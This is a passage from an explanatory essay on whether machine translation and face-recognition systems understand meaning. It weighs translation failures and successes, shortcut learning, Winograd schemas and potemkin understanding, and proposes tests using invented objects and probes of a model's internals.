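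He attributes these errors to the system's ignorance of couples, houses and embroidered towels. That explanation fits the first translation, where a translator has to notice that the contrast matters and find a way to express it. It fits the second less well, because the French text stated which car was hers, and a system could have translated that correctly without knowing anything about couples. The second error is evidence that the system translates poorly, but not clearly that it lacks ideas.

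A German example supports Hofstadter's case better. A book about Vienna between the wars used *die "Ungeraden"* for people whom nationalist professors considered politically undesirable. Google Translate translated this as "the 'odd'", because *ungerade* nearly always describes numbers that aren't divisible by two. Hofstadter thought that even much more data wouldn't solve such problems, because the system's statistics relate words only to other words and understanding requires ideas. But he saw no fundamental reason why a machine couldn't have ideas one day.

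Hofstadter expected readers to accuse him of picking bad cases, and replied that nearly every paragraph he tried had produced blunders. A blog reply, *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), accepts much of his criticism of the translations but says he "goes badly wrong in a few places".

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had studied under Hofstadter, made a broader argument in the New York Times later that year. She borrowed the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. One of her examples was Google's French translation of "I put the pig in the pen", which used *stylo*, the word for a writing pen. She argued that systems make such mistakes, and that attackers can easily fool image recognition, because the systems don't understand the situations they deal with. If she is right, the argument from failure applies to face recognition as well as translation.

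### How later systems handled the examples

In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) asked three systems to translate Bar-Hillel's passage into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, the writing instrument, while Google Translate and DeepL used *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell, a professional translator, accepts *recinto* as plausible because the boy might live on a farm, so at least two programs did what Bar-Hillel had thought unimaginable.

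The result is a problem for the argument from failure. If a single right or wrong answer could show whether a system understands, Google Translate would have understood more than GPT-4 in 2024, which few people on either side of the debate would accept. GPT-4 would very probably have answered correctly if asked whether a toy box fits inside a writing pen. If so, it had the knowledge but didn't use it when translating.

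Farrell doesn't think that Google and DeepL have a sense of size. He gave his readers a puzzle with sentences in two invented codes, and asked them to translate a new sentence by noticing which blocks of letters corresponded. The codes concealed beginner's English and Italian, and the new sentence meant "The red book is on the table." Most people translate it correctly without knowing what it is about, so a correct translation doesn't prove understanding.

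Nobody solved Farrell's other puzzle, which hid an Italian statement that *Brian di Nazareth* is a film from 1979. The correct English title is *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, and GPT-4 got this wrong too. The puzzle is weak support for Farrell's conclusion that, if Bar-Hillel was right about inference, no language model will ever be large enough. His readers understand what a film title is, and failed because they lacked one fact. A model that has the fact, or can search the web for it, may translate the title correctly.

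Small rewordings can show whether a right answer came from knowledge of the situation. Davis (2023), in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, tested the sentence "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French uses *travailler* for a person who works and *fonctionner* for a machine. Google Translate, DeepL and Bing's chatbot (which presumably ran on GPT-4) all correctly chose *travailler*. When Davis changed "mechanic" to "mechanics", only Google Translate chose the wrong verb. When he also replaced the clocks with a clock and a dishwasher, only the chatbot chose the right one.

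Neither change affects who stopped working. If Google and DeepL had chosen *travailler* because mechanics are people, they should have kept it. The chatbot's three correct answers together are better evidence of understanding than any one alone. But the chatbot also described a soup full of jalapeños as *caliente*, which means hot in temperature, not spicy. Davis warns that his collection is not a benchmark, because he looks for sentences that fail. He also reports that the systems have improved steadily since 2016.

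Hofstadter has also noticed the improvement, according to Mind Matters' *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (2022). All these trials predate Gemini's arrival in Google Translate. GPT-4o's high scores on French pronouns suggest that newer models would do better with his and her towels. We would now learn little from a correct translation of Bar-Hillel's sentence, because people have discussed it in print for more than sixty years, usually with the answer, and a model may have learned the answer from them. New sentences with the same difficulty are a fairer test. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents three sets of such sentences, built to test whether neural translations agree with common sense.

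### Shortcuts

The pattern-matching view has to explain why systems are so often right as well as why they fail. Geirhos and colleagues proposed shortcut learning as the mechanism in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in the training data, and in test data from the same source, but relies on a cue with no necessary connection to the answer. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach.

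A hypothetical example shows why training encourages this. Suppose *ungerade* means "odd" in 98 of the 100 training sentences that contain it. A model that always writes "odd" is right 98% of the time. Learning the exceptions can raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points, and may require knowledge of Austrian universities in the 1920s. An ordinary test will barely distinguish this model from one that gets every sentence right. On a challenge set with equal numbers of both meanings, the first model scores 50% and the second 100%.

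Bar-Hillel described the same problem in 1960, when translation programs used special glossaries for each field. A Russian word in a chemistry paper almost always has one English equivalent. When it means something else, he wrote, the program will produce "a meaningful but wrong translation", and the editor may have no chance to notice.

One of Davis's sentences seems to show translation systems using a shortcut. In it, a doctor and her sister shout to a man but aren't loud enough. Both are women, so "they" should be *elles* in French. Google Translate, Bing Translate and ChatGPT wrote *ils*, the masculine form. When Davis replaced "doctor" with "secretary", all three switched to *elles*. The word "her" appears in both versions, so the stereotype of the job evidently influenced the translations more than the pronoun did.

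A translation system can also use context as a shortcut. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, discuss the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." In their illustration, a statistical system treats "duck" as the verb rather than the bird because "football" is nearby. The same rule would fail on "He saw her duck. It was asleep on the football."

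Tolerance of typing errors is weak evidence of understanding for a similar reason. A system can correct "nosie" to "noise" from spelling alone. A typo that produces another real word is harder to correct, as in "The surgeon washed his hats before the operation." A reader who knows what surgeons do will correct "hats" to "hands", but so will a system trained on text where "surgeon", "washed" and "hands" often appear together.

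Some philosophers would object that knowing how people use a word is already part of understanding it. Centrone and colleagues connect the success of language models with Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning lies mainly in its use. They think this success casts doubt on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim that machines can't take in context as people do, at least judging by behavior alone. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics who demand "grounded meaning", a connection between words and the world, are applying a standard from their own theories of language.

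*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the opposing case with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages. The octopus can keep up small talk, but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. A human translator can't observe the scene in a letter either, but has seen other rooms and boxes. Whether a model can learn enough about boxes from text is partly an empirical question, and the *recinto* translations show only that it can learn enough to translate one sentence correctly.

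### When people make the same kind of error

A claim that a system with understanding would not make a particular error needs to be checked against people's results on the same task, because people also make errors about things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they understand English and know that the ark was Noah's. Passport officers know what a face is, but they sometimes accept a photograph of the wrong person.

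An error multiplies the odds that the system doesn't understand by

P(error | no understanding) / P(error | understanding)

An error on an ambiguous or badly lit input is weak evidence that a system lacks understanding, because people often fail on such inputs too. Suppose a system without understanding guesses between two meanings and is wrong 50% of the time. If competent people are wrong 2% of the time, one error multiplies the odds that the system lacks understanding by 25. If they are wrong 30% of the time, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.7.

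In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A test can miss an ability that a system has, so Firestone recommends giving people and machines comparable conditions before comparing them. For example, a translation service that passes its model one sentence at a time will get many pronouns wrong, even if the model could use the previous sentence to translate them correctly.

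In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how GPT-3.5 did on a classic psychological test. A bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the question is what someone who finds it will think is inside. GPT-3.5 passed. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 failed many variants of this kind. He concluded that it probably had no grasp of other people's beliefs.

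In 2025 Pi and colleagues repeated such tests but spelled out what the changes implied, for example that the person could see through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared. The models had apparently failed to infer what transparency means for somebody looking at the bag, which is a gap in world knowledge rather than an inability to keep track of beliefs. This isn't conclusive, because the extra sentence also brings the wording of the question closer to that of the answer, which would help a pattern matcher too.

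The distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure unless its defenders identify what prevented success and show that removing it improves performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites research in which models failed at tasks although they had encoded the necessary information, and counts this as evidence against understanding. Firestone's distinction suggests instead that the models had part of the competence and the test did not reveal it, though someone who relies on a machine translation of a dosage faces the same risk under either reading.

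### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test in 2011 that many researchers hoped a pattern matcher could not pass. It consists of Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" is the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. A French translator has to work out which is meant, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so counting neighboring words shouldn't help, much as in Bar-Hillel's pair about the inkstand.

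By 2019, systems built on large language models and trained further on similar problems solved more than 90% of Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reviews this history. The schemas had turned out to be easier to solve without common sense than their designers expected, and the paper does not conclude that machines had acquired it.

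Critics who set a test and then dismiss the result when a machine passes can seem to be changing their standard. They are right that a pass may show little, but if an error lowers the probability that a system understands, a correct answer has to raise it, at least slightly. The two effects can be very unequal. Suppose that a system with understanding gets 98% of the schemas right and a well-trained pattern matcher gets 95%. A correct answer barely changes the odds of understanding, multiplying them by 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03, while an error multiplies the odds against it by 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5. A critic can therefore consistently treat failures as more informative than successes, but only with some evidence that pattern matchers do well on the test.

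### Definitions without use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

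They put this formally. Let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as a correct definition or example of the concept and 0 if not, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a human might hold,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A machine might interpret a concept in a way no human would. It could then answer every question correctly on an exam designed for people and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend. Where it occurs, the exam isn't a valid test of the machine.

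They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example themselves, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In another test, each model produced an example or a counterexample and later judged whether its output fitted the concept. The table shows error rates for four of the models, in percent, after a correct definition. The last column shows how often a model judged that its example didn't fit the concept or that its counterexample did.

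| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

Mancoridis and colleagues published the figures for classification and self-contradiction at twice these values, so that guessing would score 100%. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results. The objection is fair, but the review also halves the figures for producing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

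The review's better objection is that the study had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can use it, but pupils can recite a French grammar rule and break it in the next sentence. The reviewer still guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems right for many of the tasks. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

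Other cases look more like ordinary slips. In another experiment, a model wrote a question about how two people were related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but rejected this answer when asked to check it. Many people would need to draw a family tree to be sure, and might get the answer wrong even if they know what a cousin is.

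The study shows that a good explanation from a model is weak evidence that the model will act on it, but not that the models understood nothing. The model that could identify the meaning of the French idiom for goosebumps but translated it differently is a similar case, although there it was following its prompt. The models in the study are no longer current. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps before it answers, rarely contradicted itself, so self-contradiction isn't a fixed property of language models. But it still got half of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can be consistent without being correct.

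### What matching a face requires

A false match between two lookalikes is no evidence about whether a face recognition system understands faces. The passport officers understand faces, and they still mistake one person for another. Comparing two photographs may require only measuring how alike they are. By 2017 the best algorithm in one study did this slightly better than the median forensic examiner, without any knowledge of people.

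Printed glasses that make a face recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else are better evidence for Mitchell's view. No person would mistake one colleague for another because of a colorful frame, so the network must use some features that people don't. These features may be shortcuts that happened to separate the people in the training photographs, or they may carry real information about identity that people can't see. We can't tell which from a successful attack. Firestone also points to experiments in which people could often guess what a machine had mistaken an image for when the image was designed to fool it, so machine and human vision may differ less than the attacks suggest. Whether the features are shortcuts or real information, the attack is evidence more about perception than about understanding.

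Judging what a match means requires understanding. In the Jacksonville case, a sex offender had sent another man's photographs. Nobody had designed the software to consider who the sender was, so we can't infer from its failure to do so what such software could learn. The police officers understood that photographs can be stolen but didn't apply that knowledge. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance therefore fits the officers better than the software.

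Translation has no such clear division between matching and interpreting. A system can translate "The red book is on the table" from patterns alone, as Farrell's readers did. For the inkstand in the pen, it has to consider the situation, or something that reliably stands in for it, before choosing a word. The argument from failure is therefore more relevant to translation, but mainly for sentences whose wording alone doesn't settle the translation.

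### Evidence that could separate the views

Consistency across related inputs is the easiest evidence to collect. Metamorphic tests check it without a known answer, but pairs like Bar-Hillel's allow a stricter score, because the tester can require a system to get both sentences right. A program that always writes *plume* gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. If a system gets a share a of the sentences right, its share of correct pairs must lie between 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and a. The pair score therefore adds a lot at 60% sentence accuracy, where it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, but little at 95%, where it must be between 90% and 95%.

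The sentences also have to involve objects that a model can't have encountered in training. For example, a text might define a "flimp" as a steel spring two millimetres long and then state, "The flimp was in the pen." Here "pen" probably means the writing instrument, but if the flimp were two metres long, it would probably mean an enclosure. Because "flimp" is an invented word, a model can't have learned which kind of pen a flimp goes in and would have to work from the stated size. A system that got many such pairs right, with different invented objects and different ambiguous words, would be doing what Bar-Hillel thought no program could do.

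Researchers can also look inside the model. According to Keller and Eisenmann, some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts, and parts of some models reason in several steps. They argue that critics are wrong to infer from a simple training goal, predicting the next word, that the model can only have memorised patterns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that such findings make it hard to defend the view that models only imitate, provided that a theory of understanding explains what the findings mean.

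Researchers could test whether a model uses size to translate "pen" by changing its internal representation of the box so that the model treats the box as tiny, while leaving the text alone. If the model then translated "pen" as the writing instrument, it must have been using size. Finding information about size inside the model wouldn't be enough, since the model might not use it when it translates. The model might also translate one sentence using knowledge of sizes and the next using word association, as Beckmann and Queloz report that models, unlike people, run several different mechanisms side by side. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite mistakes, and credits current models with substantial understanding in limited areas.

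Another test is whether a system recognises that it lacks information. One of Hofstadter's Chinese passages contained a phrase whose characters literally mean "south book room go walk". Google Translate wrote "South study walking". Hofstadter didn't understand the phrase either, but he could tell that the literal reading made no sense in the passage, so he searched the web and found that it was the title of an assistant to the emperor.

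A tester could give a system "How many shots did you take?" both alone and after a sentence about a nurse and a vaccine. A system that understood the problem would ask what the question means in the first case and translate it in the second. A system that always asks, or never asks, would get one case in each pair right but never both. The instructions must allow the system to ask questions, or the test will measure how well it follows instructions. A model could also learn to ask whenever it sees certain words, so this test, like the others, needs new material.

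The equivalent for a face search is to report that a photograph shows too little of the face to identify anyone. Most people would say this about a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Image-quality software can often detect the same problem by counting the pixels between the eyes, which nobody would call understanding.
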